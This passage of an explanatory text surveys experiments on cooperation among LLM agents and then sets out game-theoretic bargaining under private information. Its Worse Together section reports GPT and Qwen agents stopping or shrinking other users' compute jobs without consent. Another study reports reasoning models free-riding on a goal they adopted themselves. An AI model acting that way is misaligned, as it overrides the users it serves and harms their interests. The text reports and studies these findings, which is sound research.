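- In the threshold game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and whoever doesn't contribute also keeps 1.
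- In the shared-resource game, each agent takes either a modest share of the stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the larger share in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

The simulation then followed a population of 512 users through repeated cycles:

1. **Play.** The program forms random groups until every user's assistant has played four games, and rescales each assistant's total payoff to lie between 0 and 1.
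2. **Imitation.** Each user compares payoffs with one other user, picked at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much more the other user earned. It is 50 per cent if the two earned the same, 55 per cent if the other earned 0.2 more, and 45 per cent if the other earned 0.2 less.
3. **Mutation.** A user's model and attitude each have a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random.
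4. **New strategy.** Anyone whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy of the matching kind.

A small payoff advantage thus has little effect in one cycle, but the simulation ran for 2,000 cycles. The table shows averages over the last 100 cycles of 100 runs. Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible and 100 per cent the best.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
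|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23 per cent in the threshold game is not a success, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24 per cent. Such a group scores above zero because the worst result in that game is to miss the threshold by one contributor.

Group size matters partly because, in a larger group, contributors to the public good get back less of each unit they contribute. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of Collective assistants by chance. If half of all users have them, one in 16 random groups of four has only Collective assistants. These groups do well, and other users copy their members. Groups of 64 are almost never all Collective, so a Collective assistant nearly always plays alongside Selfish ones, which earn more.

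In the public goods game, cooperation fails because each agent gains by not contributing. In the threshold game, when exactly half of the group contributes, no contributor gains by stopping, because the group would miss the threshold and that contributor's payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Cooperation can still collapse, because the free riders in that group earn 3 and users who look only at payoffs copy them until too few contributors remain.

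Asking for a public-spirited strategy did not always produce a good one. When 64 of Gemini's Collective strategies shared a resource with no Selfish ones present, they achieved only half the possible welfare. But in the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated enough to do fairly well among themselves, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result.

The simulation assumed that users could see one another's payoffs and switch freely, and that assistants could neither talk to nor recognise one another. It also used small, fast models at a low reasoning setting. Changing how strongly users responded to payoffs changed the figures, but larger groups were still at greater risk. The results therefore show which way imitation pushes when nothing counteracts it, but they can't predict how fast or how far a real market would move.

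### The collective-risk game

Willis and colleagues told the models which attitude to take. Without such an instruction, a model's goal is less clear. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined this with the collective-risk game, which other researchers designed to study how groups deal with climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all the players' savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

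If p = 0.9, a player who gives the fair share in a successful group keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with a probability of 0.1, or 4 on average. If p = 0.1, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 on average, while the fair share still leaves 20, so the group does better on average if nobody contributes. The two options have the same average payoff at p = 0.5.

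For any p below 1, nobody contributing is an equilibrium, since no player can fill the pool alone. Contributions that add up to exactly 120 can also be an equilibrium. In that case, a player who gives their share x keeps 40 − x, while a player who withholds everything makes the group miss the target and keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is at least as good if x is no more than 40p. Six players can reach 120 within that limit only if 6 × 40p is at least 120, so p must be at least 0.5. At high risk the game therefore resembles a stag hunt.

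Huynh and colleagues had six copies of each of five models play at different levels of risk. The table gives the average number of units a player contributed over a whole game. In the version with a stated goal, the prompt told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | Usual prompt, p = 0 | Usual prompt, average of p = 0.1 and 0.9 | Stated goal, p = 0 | Stated goal, p = 0.1 | Stated goal, p = 0.9 |
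|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | *0* | *10* | *0* | *0* | *20* |

With the usual prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Extreme caution could explain contributing a fair share at p = 0.1, because a player may prefer a certain 20 to a small chance of losing everything. But neither caution nor generosity can explain contributing at p = 0, where there is no loss to prevent and the money helps nobody.

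Stating the goal removed most of these pointless contributions, except Grok's. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Ignorance of the odds doesn't fully explain this either. When the researchers asked in separate questions which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk while their contributions hardly did. Human groups did respond to the risk in the original experiment, where half reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

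### Why cooperation among copies proves little

Researchers often test a model in self-play, where it plays with copies of itself. In self-play at p = 0.9, an agent that always gives 2 and an agent that weighs the risk would produce identical games, and both would look cooperative and sensible. Researchers can tell them apart only by changing the stakes or the partners.

Huynh and colleagues therefore placed one model among five scripted partners. Partners who always give 4 fill the pool without help, while the target is out of reach if they always give 0. The best reply to both is to give nothing, but no model consistently did so. Across 1,000 games with various scripts, the models played perfectly in 186, and in all of those the fair share happened to be the best choice. Contributing early can be reasonable while a model learns how its partners play, but Grok gave an average of 16 units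 after generous partners had filled the pool, and Qwen gave 12 after the target had become impossible. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

Self-play also hides how easily a group can fail when one member behaves differently. Groups made up only of Gemini agents contributed exactly enough to reach the target in every game. Qwen agents tended to contribute 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

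How well a model does under imitation depends on which players it is compared with. Within one game, the player who gives least always keeps most, so when the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen and groups failed more often. When Huynh and colleagues drew groups of six from a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini's fair contributions at moderate and high risk. This is compatible with the result of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the group that plays together, because Huynh and colleagues kept the group at six and enlarged only the population around it.

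The payoffs in LLM experiments are another difficulty. Fehr and Gächter's students took their earnings home, and the agents in Leibo and colleagues' game learned from the apples they collected as rewards. An LLM only reads that it has 40 units. Unless the prompt supplies a goal, the model has to infer what whoever wrote the prompt wants, so researchers may not know which game it is playing. It is also uncertain whether a model that is generous with 40 imaginary units would be as generous with its user's savings.

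Wording can therefore change the result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 freely downloadable models through several classic experiments, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the factories' game. In that game, reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. However, changes in presentation alone affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as a moral framing or a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111.

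Bin Tareaf also compared the models with people in a public goods game. In the first round, 8 of 11 models contributed about as much as people do, but none matched people's contributions at the end. So a model that starts out like a person may respond quite differently to what the other players do.

### Whether better reasoning helps

Thinking longer does not necessarily prevent these mistakes, because if the incentive is to defect, good reasoning from self-interest leads to defection. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round an agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The organiser multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6. Each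 agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if all had contributed everything in the first group, and 40 if none had contributed.

The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding. None of the four conventional models did this, but OpenAI's o1-preview did so 51 per cent of the time and o1-mini 69 per cent. The prompt did not tell the agents to maximise their own earnings, so the free riders adopted that aim on their own. The newer o3-mini free-rode 7 per cent of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at the medium one, and 30 per cent at the high one. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the result is best taken as a warning that models that reason well do not always cooperate.

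In other games, restraint serves an agent's own interest. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model manage households that produce some of their own electricity and draw the rest from a shared reserve. The reserve refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. Each agent was instructed to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity, but the agents couldn't communicate.

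The four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) preserved it almost perfectly. When the researchers lowered the maximum rate of replacement to 9.17 kWh, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They could have prevented this by switching off some flexible demand.

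To test whether selfishness caused the depletion, the researchers calculated how agents that cared only about their own supply would act. If such agents valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, they would keep the reserve healthy. At 90 per cent, they would run it down about as far as the models did. The models therefore acted like very impatient agents, although their instructions asked them to keep the supply going. The calculation considers only simple policies and assumes no final round, whereas the real runs ended after 24 rounds, a limit the agents didn't know. Still, it suggests that the agents could have avoided the depletion without any change in incentives.

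More reasoning helped Gemini here. Its reserve fell short of the most productive level by 10 per cent on average at the high reasoning setting, compared with 46 per cent at the low setting. GPT and Grok showed no significant change. A plausible reading of the two studies is that reasoning makes an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has adopted. This would help the group when a far-sighted agent would conserve the resource, and harm it when such an agent would free-ride.

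### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

In most of these games, the agents don't represent anyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used more realistic tasks, in which several people's requests compete for the same resource. They compared a single agent that serves all users, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user has their own agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

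In one task, between 4 and 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight, but their shared computing budget is too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, 92 jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the budget is 100 million. The deadlines make clear that some jobs matter much more than others. The score is the total value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible total.

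| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

A coordinator may raise the total by sacrificing one user's minor job to another's urgent one, so a team's lower total is not necessarily a conflict, in the sense of a loss that could have been avoided without making any user worse off. But much of the teams' loss was waste. Teams used tokens on jobs they never finished, and many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 members to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

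GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank another user's job without the consent of that user's agent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 never did. Although these takeovers hurt the users whose jobs were cut, runs with them usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because an agent was at least deciding what to cut.

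The most effective remedy was adding a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better than leaderless teams in every version the researchers tried, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even outperformed the coordinator, though teams of sixteen did not.

A lead is not always necessary. In a related task, four users wanted their software changes merged before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 92 per cent. Once all agents knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one. This suggests that those teams mainly lacked an agreed ranking. Such a ranking would be harder to supply without a manager, when every user considers their own work the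 most urgent.

The coordinator also has the advantage of seeing everything the users have said. This mattered more for some models than others in a third task, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded 93 per cent of the time and its coordinator 97 per cent. When the facts arrived in several calls, the teams fell to 57 per cent and the coordinator only to 93. Opus 5's teams trailed its coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both conditions, so scattered information wasn't their main problem. They tended to book urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Firmer instructions about booking and about acting on what other callers said raised their success rate above the coordinator's.

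When groups arranged a shared meal or trip, some agents placed the order before reading a message from another user's agent. Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 runs that had failed to honour a particular user's request. Agents honoured the request in 46 per cent of reruns with no changes, and in 73 per cent when the system blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

### When identical agents crowd one option

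Copies of a model can underuse a resource even when each would gain by acting differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one last chance to submit a job to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Server A had recently recovered from a failure, and the agents saw a record of a successful request that proved it was working again.

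Almost every agent run by GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 then chose A. This left B idle, and the groups completed about six jobs out of a possible eight. An agent that chooses A along with eight others succeeds with probability 6/9, but it would be certain to succeed at B. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, and the temptation of a higher individual payoff does not explain it. If seven agents chose A and two chose B, none would gain by switching. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite error. It sent two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs.

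Agents that receive the same prompt choose each server with the same probabilities. If they choose independently, they can complete at most 7.4 jobs on average, by each picking A with a probability of about 0.74. Haiku agents all still chose A when told that nine of them were competing.

Sol and Gemini groups did better when each agent's prompt contained its own random number, with no instruction on how to use it. Sol groups completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini groups completed 7.25 instead of 5. The groups did much worse when all nine agents saw the same number than when each saw a different one, although the overall share of requests going to each server was nearly the same. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers.

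Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) observed the same problem in a simpler task in *Theory of Scene*. Two agents had to collect coloured balls, but got nothing if both reached for the same one. Identical agents collided, changed their minds in the same way and collided again. Having each agent predict the other's move helped only somewhat, since a copy that predicts its partner mostly repeats its own reasoning. The agents did far better when a prompt had them work out who should do what from roles that everyone could see, such as "leader" and "follower".

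Yuan and colleagues also tried this method in GovSim without letting the agents talk. The group's total catch was 400, compared with 207 when the agents tried to predict one another. The payoff rules were the same in both cases, so some of what looks like greed in a shared fishery may come from agents having no common idea of how much each should take.

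## Bargaining when each side's limits are private

Unlike the agents in most of the games so far, negotiators usually don't know what the others stand to gain and lose. Each knows the worst terms it would accept but has to guess the other side's. Demanding too much may lose the deal, and demanding too little gives away part of the gain. Asking does little good, since each side has a reason to claim it needs better terms than it does.

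### The risk in a single demand

Agents A and B again dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability 0.5 and would lose 0.1 by fighting. B would lose b by fighting. B knows b, but A knows only that b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A makes one demand, x. B either accepts and keeps 1 − x, or fights.

B fights if 1 − x is less than 0.5 − b, or equivalently if b is less than x − 0.5. B therefore always accepts a demand of 0.5. If A demands more, B fights with probability (x − 0.5)/0.4 and accepts with probability (0.9 − x)/0.4. A fight is worth 0.4 to A.

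| A's demand | Probability of a fight | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |

A's best demand is 0.65. If A raises its demand x by a tiny amount ε, B still accepts with probability (0.9 − x)/0.4, and A gains ε. With probability ε/0.4, the increase turns an acceptance into a fight, and A loses x − 0.4. The expected gain and loss are equal when 0.9 − x = x − 0.4, so x = 0.65.

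A therefore accepts a 37.5 per cent risk of a fight, although a deal that both prefer exists whatever B's cost of fighting is. Compared with the safe demand, A gains 0.056 on average and B loses 0.122, so the fights destroy 0.066 on average. B fights when its cost is below 0.15, so A ends up fighting the opponents with the lowest costs.

Fearon used a model of this kind to dispute the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that states are very unlikely to fight if they agree on their relative strength. A and B agree that their chances of winning are even, but they may still fight because A misjudges what B is willing to bear. In some accounts of the Korean War, North Korea similarly misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North.

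How much risk A takes depends on its own cost and on how uncertain it is about B's. If A's cost is a and B's is equally likely to be anywhere between l and h, A's best demand is 0.5 + (h − a)/2. If that is less than 0.5 + l, A demands 0.5 + l instead, which B accepts whatever its cost.

| A's cost | Range of B's cost | A's best demand | Probability of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.70 | 50% |
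| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.625 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.1 | exactly 0.2 | 0.70 | 0% |

B's average cost is 0.2 in every row. When A knows only that B's cost is between 0.1 and 0.3, it doesn't know exactly how much B would concede, but the extra it might win by demanding more isn't worth the risk of a fight. So uncertainty does not always lead to conflict. However, Fearon proves that if B's cost might be close to zero, there is always some risk of war when A's own cost is low enough.

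The risk also depends on who sets the terms. If custom or a mediator fixed an even split, B would accept it whatever its losses from fighting would be, and A would be better off than if it fought. In this example, hidden information makes fighting possible, but A's attempt to get more than the safe share brings it about.

### Sealed offers from a buyer and a seller

Often both sides have private limits, so neither can be sure that any deal would benefit both. Suppose a seller would accept any price above their cost, c, and a buyer would pay any price below their value, v. Each knows only their own number, and both numbers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple rule for this situation, called a double auction. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at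 least the seller's asking price, they trade, and in the standard version the price is halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Both sides have a reason to shade their offers, since a buyer who bids less pays less if the trade goes through, and a seller who asks for more receives more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* (2012) works out a linear equilibrium in which the seller asks for α + kc and the buyer bids β + mv, where c is the seller's cost, v is the good's value to the buyer, and the other terms are constants.

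1. **The buyer.** Raising the bid by ε brings about a new trade with probability ε/k, and that trade is worth v − bid. It also adds ε/2 to the price of the trades that would have happened anyway, which have probability (bid − α)/k. These balance when v − bid = (bid − α)/2, so bid = 2v/3 + α/3.
2. **The seller.** The highest possible bid is β + m. Raising the asking price by ε adds ε/2 to the price with probability (β + m − ask)/m, and loses a trade worth ask − c with probability ε/m. These balance when ask = 2c/3 + (β + m)/3.
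3. **Both together.** The two results must match the assumed lines, so k and m are both 2/3, β = α/3 and α = (β + 2/3)/3. The solution is α = 1/4 and β = 1/12.

The buyer therefore bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. The bid meets the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

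If every beneficial trade took place, the average gain per pair would be 1/6. The gain g = v − c has a density of 1 − g, so the trades that do take place yield

∫ g(1 − g) dg, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64,

or 84 per cent of the possible total. Trade would benefit half of all pairs, but only 28 per cent of pairs trade. The loss in value is smaller than the loss in trades because the pairs that fail are those with least to gain.

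This is one of many equilibria. If both sides expect a price of 0.5, each can offer that price when it is acceptable and otherwise make an offer the other side is sure to reject. They then get 75 per cent of the possible gains, but only 27 per cent if they expect a price of 0.9, because few buyers can pay it. People seem to do fairly well under this rule. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight laboratory experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the gains and made offers that broadly resembled the straight-line equilibrium.

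### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A different procedure, such as open haggling or a clever mediator, might seem able to recover the missing 16 per cent. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can. Their theorem assumes the following:

- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and one buyer can pay for it with money.
- Each knows their own valuation of the object but not the other's. The two valuations are statistically independent.
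- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap. Trade may therefore be beneficial or not.
- Both are neutral towards risk, and the value they place on the object doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Both take part voluntarily. Knowing their own valuation, neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.
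- Both play equilibrium strategies.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more and never otherwise.

The proof begins with the revelation principle, which allows it to consider only procedures in which both sides report their valuations honestly. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their true valuations and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because a side that did could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game.

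*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a short version of the rest of the argument. Suppose that whenever the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c, the mediator charges the buyer c and pays the seller v. Both sides then report honestly, because each side's report affects whether it trades but not the price it gets. But each side gains v − c from a trade that creates only v − c in total, so the mediator must cover a shortfall of v − c.

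The mediator could try to cover this with entry fees. No other procedure that brings honest reports and all the beneficial trades would do better, because all such procedures give each type the same expected payoff, apart from a fixed amount such as a fee. Since participation is voluntary, a fee can't exceed what the type with the least to gain expects to gain. For the buyer, this is the type with the lowest possible value, v₀, who gains v₀ − c when that is positive. For the seller, it is the type with the highest possible cost, c₁, who gains v − c₁ when that is positive. If the intervals overlap, c₁ is greater than v₀, and these two gains always add up to less than v − c, so the fees can't cover the shortfall.

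In the example with values between 0 and 1, the least promising types gain nothing, so the mediator can't charge a fee and needs an average subsidy of 1/6 per pair. That subsidy equals all the possible gains from trade, but it would recover only the 16 per cent that the sealed offers miss. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, without a subsidy, no bargaining rule can do better on average than the straight-line equilibrium. A profit-maximising broker who controlled the trade would reduce the gains further by allowing a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2.

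### Where the theorem does not apply

If the seller's highest possible cost is below the buyer's lowest possible value, both will always agree to trade at any fixed price in between. The dispute between A and B is an example, since an even split is always acceptable to both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that wars over a divisible prize are unavoidable when only the costs of fighting are private.

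The theorem also does not always hold when valuations can take only a few separate values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, with equal probability. Trade is beneficial only if the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and at a fixed price of 2 both sides agree to trade only in that case. Ausubel and colleagues note that fully efficient trade may also be possible when the two valuations are correlated. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the value of the object does not depend on wealth, and show that efficient trade is then possible in some cases.

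The initial division of ownership also matters. When two people who share a business want to split up, neither knows beforehand whether they will buy the other's share or sell their own. Exaggerating the value of the business would help them as a seller but hurt them as a buyer, so each has less reason to misstate it. Ausubel and colleagues report that when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the partners can always transfer the business to whoever values it more, as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent.

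Competition reduces the loss. In a market with m buyers and m sellers, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m², so doubling the number of traders cuts it to about a quarter.

Bargaining can fail more severely than in the situations the theorem covers if one side doesn't know what the object is worth to it. Efficient trade is then not guaranteed, even if the buyer always values the object more than the owner does. Suppose a used car is worth c to its owner and 1.5c to a buyer, and only the owner knows c, which is again anywhere between 0 and 1. At any price P, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than P to them. Those cars are worth P/2 to their owners on average, and so 0.75P to the buyer, who would lose money on average. No procedure can produce any trade, although every sale could benefit both sides. This is a version of the problem Akerlof described in 1970. For all the cars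 to sell, they would have to be worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the owner.

### Delay as a way of learning

In practice, sealed offers have the weakness that the equilibrium requires both sides to walk away for good when the bid falls short of the asking price. If the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer bids 0.48, each can then work out the other's limit and see that a deal was possible. Of all pairs, 22 per cent miss a possible deal this way. Real negotiators would try again, but if they expected to, they would have made different first offers.

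When bargaining can continue, a refusal carries information. Suppose a seller whose cost is known to be 0 makes repeated offers to a buyer whose value is anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers with high values lose more by waiting, so they accept early at high prices, while buyers with low values hold out for a discount. After each refusal, the seller infers that the buyer's value is probably low and lowers the price.

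Let δ again be the weight on the next round, here the next offer, and let r = √(1 − δ). Solving the equations that Ausubel and colleagues give for this kind of game yields an opening price of r/(1 + r), and each later price is the previous one divided by 1 + r. If a year's delay reduces the value of a deal by 25 per cent and the seller makes one offer a year, r is 0.5 and the prices are 0.33, 0.22, 0.15 and so on. A buyer with a value of 0.67 can gain 0.33 now or 0.44 next year. A gain of 0.44 next year is worth 0.33 today, so this buyer is indifferent between accepting now and waiting.

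| Seller's offers | Opening price | Seller's expected gain | Buyers who accept within the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Once a year | 0.33 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Once a month | 0.13 | 0.07 | 82% |
| Once a day | 0.03 | 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

More frequent offers hurt the seller because buyers won't pay much now if they expect a lower price soon. The seller therefore has to start low, and nearly everyone buys early. This prediction, called the Coase conjecture, suggests that private information on one side needn't cause much delay if the parties can make offers quickly and can't commit to stop making them.

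This result assumes that the buyer's response depends only on the current offer and not on how the seller behaved before. Without this assumption, when the buyer's possible values extend down to the seller's cost, as they do here, there are other equilibria in which the seller keeps the price high for longer. The pull towards early agreement also weakens when both sides have private information. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that trade then often comes only after costly delay, because the bargainers have to learn something about each other before they can agree. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies however quickly offers are made. For two traders who discount the future at the same rate, a late deal is equivalent to an immediate one with a lower probability, so the theorem implies that some beneficial trades must be delayed or never happen.

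Private information can explain strikes. A firm usually knows its profits better than the union does, and any firm would like the union to believe it can't afford higher wages. But a profitable firm loses more from each day without production, so a firm that endures a long strike gives some evidence that it can't pay more. The strike is wasteful, since both sides would have been better off signing the eventual contract on the first day, but at that point the union had no reason to believe the firm. *Strikes and Holdouts* (1992) adds an option for American unions that earlier models ignored. Their members can keep working under the expired contract while talks continue, so an agreement can be delayed without a stoppage.

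Fighting may work similarly if it happens in stages. A state that can bear losses easily will keep fighting after others would have given in, so its enemy may make a better offer. The comparison with strikes is imperfect, because a battle also changes the balance of power that the two sides are trying to assess. If private information about costs were the only obstacle to a settlement, and the two sides could exchange offers throughout the war, most wars should be short.

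### Whether both sides can rationally expect to win

Hidden strength raises a further difficulty because B's hidden weapons affect A's payoff from a fight as well as B's, whereas B's cost of fighting affects only B's own payoff. Each side therefore has to consider what the other's behaviour implies about its own chances of winning.

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to well over 100 per cent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. Russia refused to make real concessions because it believed Japan would not dare to attack.

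Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism could lead rational states to war. Their objection draws on Robert Aumann's result that two rational agents who start from the same assumptions can't hold different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay used similar reasoning to argue that if a war requires both sides to choose it, each should treat the other's willingness to fight as a sign of strength, so mutual optimism should disappear before the fighting starts.

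Suppose two states each have a strength between 0 and 1 that only they know, and the stronger one would win a prize worth 1 in a fight. Fighting reduces each state's payoff by 0.1. They fight only if both insist on it, and otherwise split the prize evenly. If only states stronger than 0.6 insist, a state with a strength of 0.7 that ends up fighting will face an opponent between 0.6 and 1 and win only a quarter of the time, so it should settle. It would overestimate its chances if it reasoned only that it is stronger than 70 per cent of possible opponents, which would make a fight seem worth 0.6, more than the even split. Whichever states insist, the weakest of them would lose to almost any opponent that also insists, so it should settle too. In equilibrium, practically no state insists and there is no war.

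Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this conclusion depends on giving each side the power to prevent the war. A state can usually start a war alone. If either state in the example could do that, its choice to attack would matter only when the other would have settled. Opponents who would settle are the weak ones, so attacking becomes more attractive. Slantchev and Tarar showed that in a more standard bargaining model, where one side makes a demand and the other can respond with force, rational states can fight because both are optimistic.

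The dispute is therefore largely about which model fits real crises. A state facing an attack can often avoid it by conceding enough, but it may not know how much is enough, and the attacker may not be willing to limit its demands to what a strong opponent would accept. Mutual optimism then leads to war in much the same way as A's uncertainty about B's cost does.

Leaders may not reason this way. If private information about strength were often important, a rational government that met unexpected resistance should sometimes conclude that its own chances of winning were lower than it had thought. Fearon wrote that he did not know "a single clear instance" of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He thought limits on human reasoning might explain disagreements about strength better than private information does.

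### Experiments with an unknown sum

Laboratory experiments can control who knows what. In Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, two players had to agree on how to divide a sum of money. One player knew the size of the sum, and the other knew only the probabilities of two possible sizes. If they didn't agree, neither received any money. The researchers called this outcome a strike.

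The uninformed player faces the same choice as A. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be $2 or $6. A demand of nearly $2 is safe, but a demand of nearly $6 yields almost $3 on average, so it can be worth the risk of a strike. If the pie is either $4 or $6, the safe demand is better. In general, the theory predicts strikes when the large pie multiplied by its probability exceeds the small pie. Forsythe and colleagues found this condition very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. They also found that subjects differed considerably in altruism and attitudes to risk, which the theory doesn't allow for.

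Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended this to six possible pie sizes. The players had ten seconds to agree, and could change their offers at any time but couldn't talk. Theory predicts more strikes over small pies, whatever the rules of bargaining. In equilibrium, acting as if the pie is small must carry a greater risk of a strike, because otherwise a player who knew the pie was large would always do so and pay less.

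As predicted, strikes became less frequent when the pie was larger. Subjects split small pies equally. With large pies, most results were close to one of two equilibria, one favouring equal shares and the other agreement. The subjects' behaviour early in the ten seconds predicted strikes about as well as the size of the pie did, and using both improved the prediction, so information and incentives explain only part of what happened.

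Earlier experiments, which Camerer and colleagues review, support the same conclusion in two ways. In games where theory predicted no disagreements, players still failed to agree in 10 to 20 per cent of cases. Many of these failures arose because the points they were dividing were worth more money to one player than to the other, and each favoured the idea of fairness that suited them, either equal points or equal money. Conversely, when both sides had private information and could talk freely, they disagreed less than theory predicts. When they could make only a single offer, disagreements were more common and the theory's main predictions held surprisingly well.

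### Used cars and online haggling

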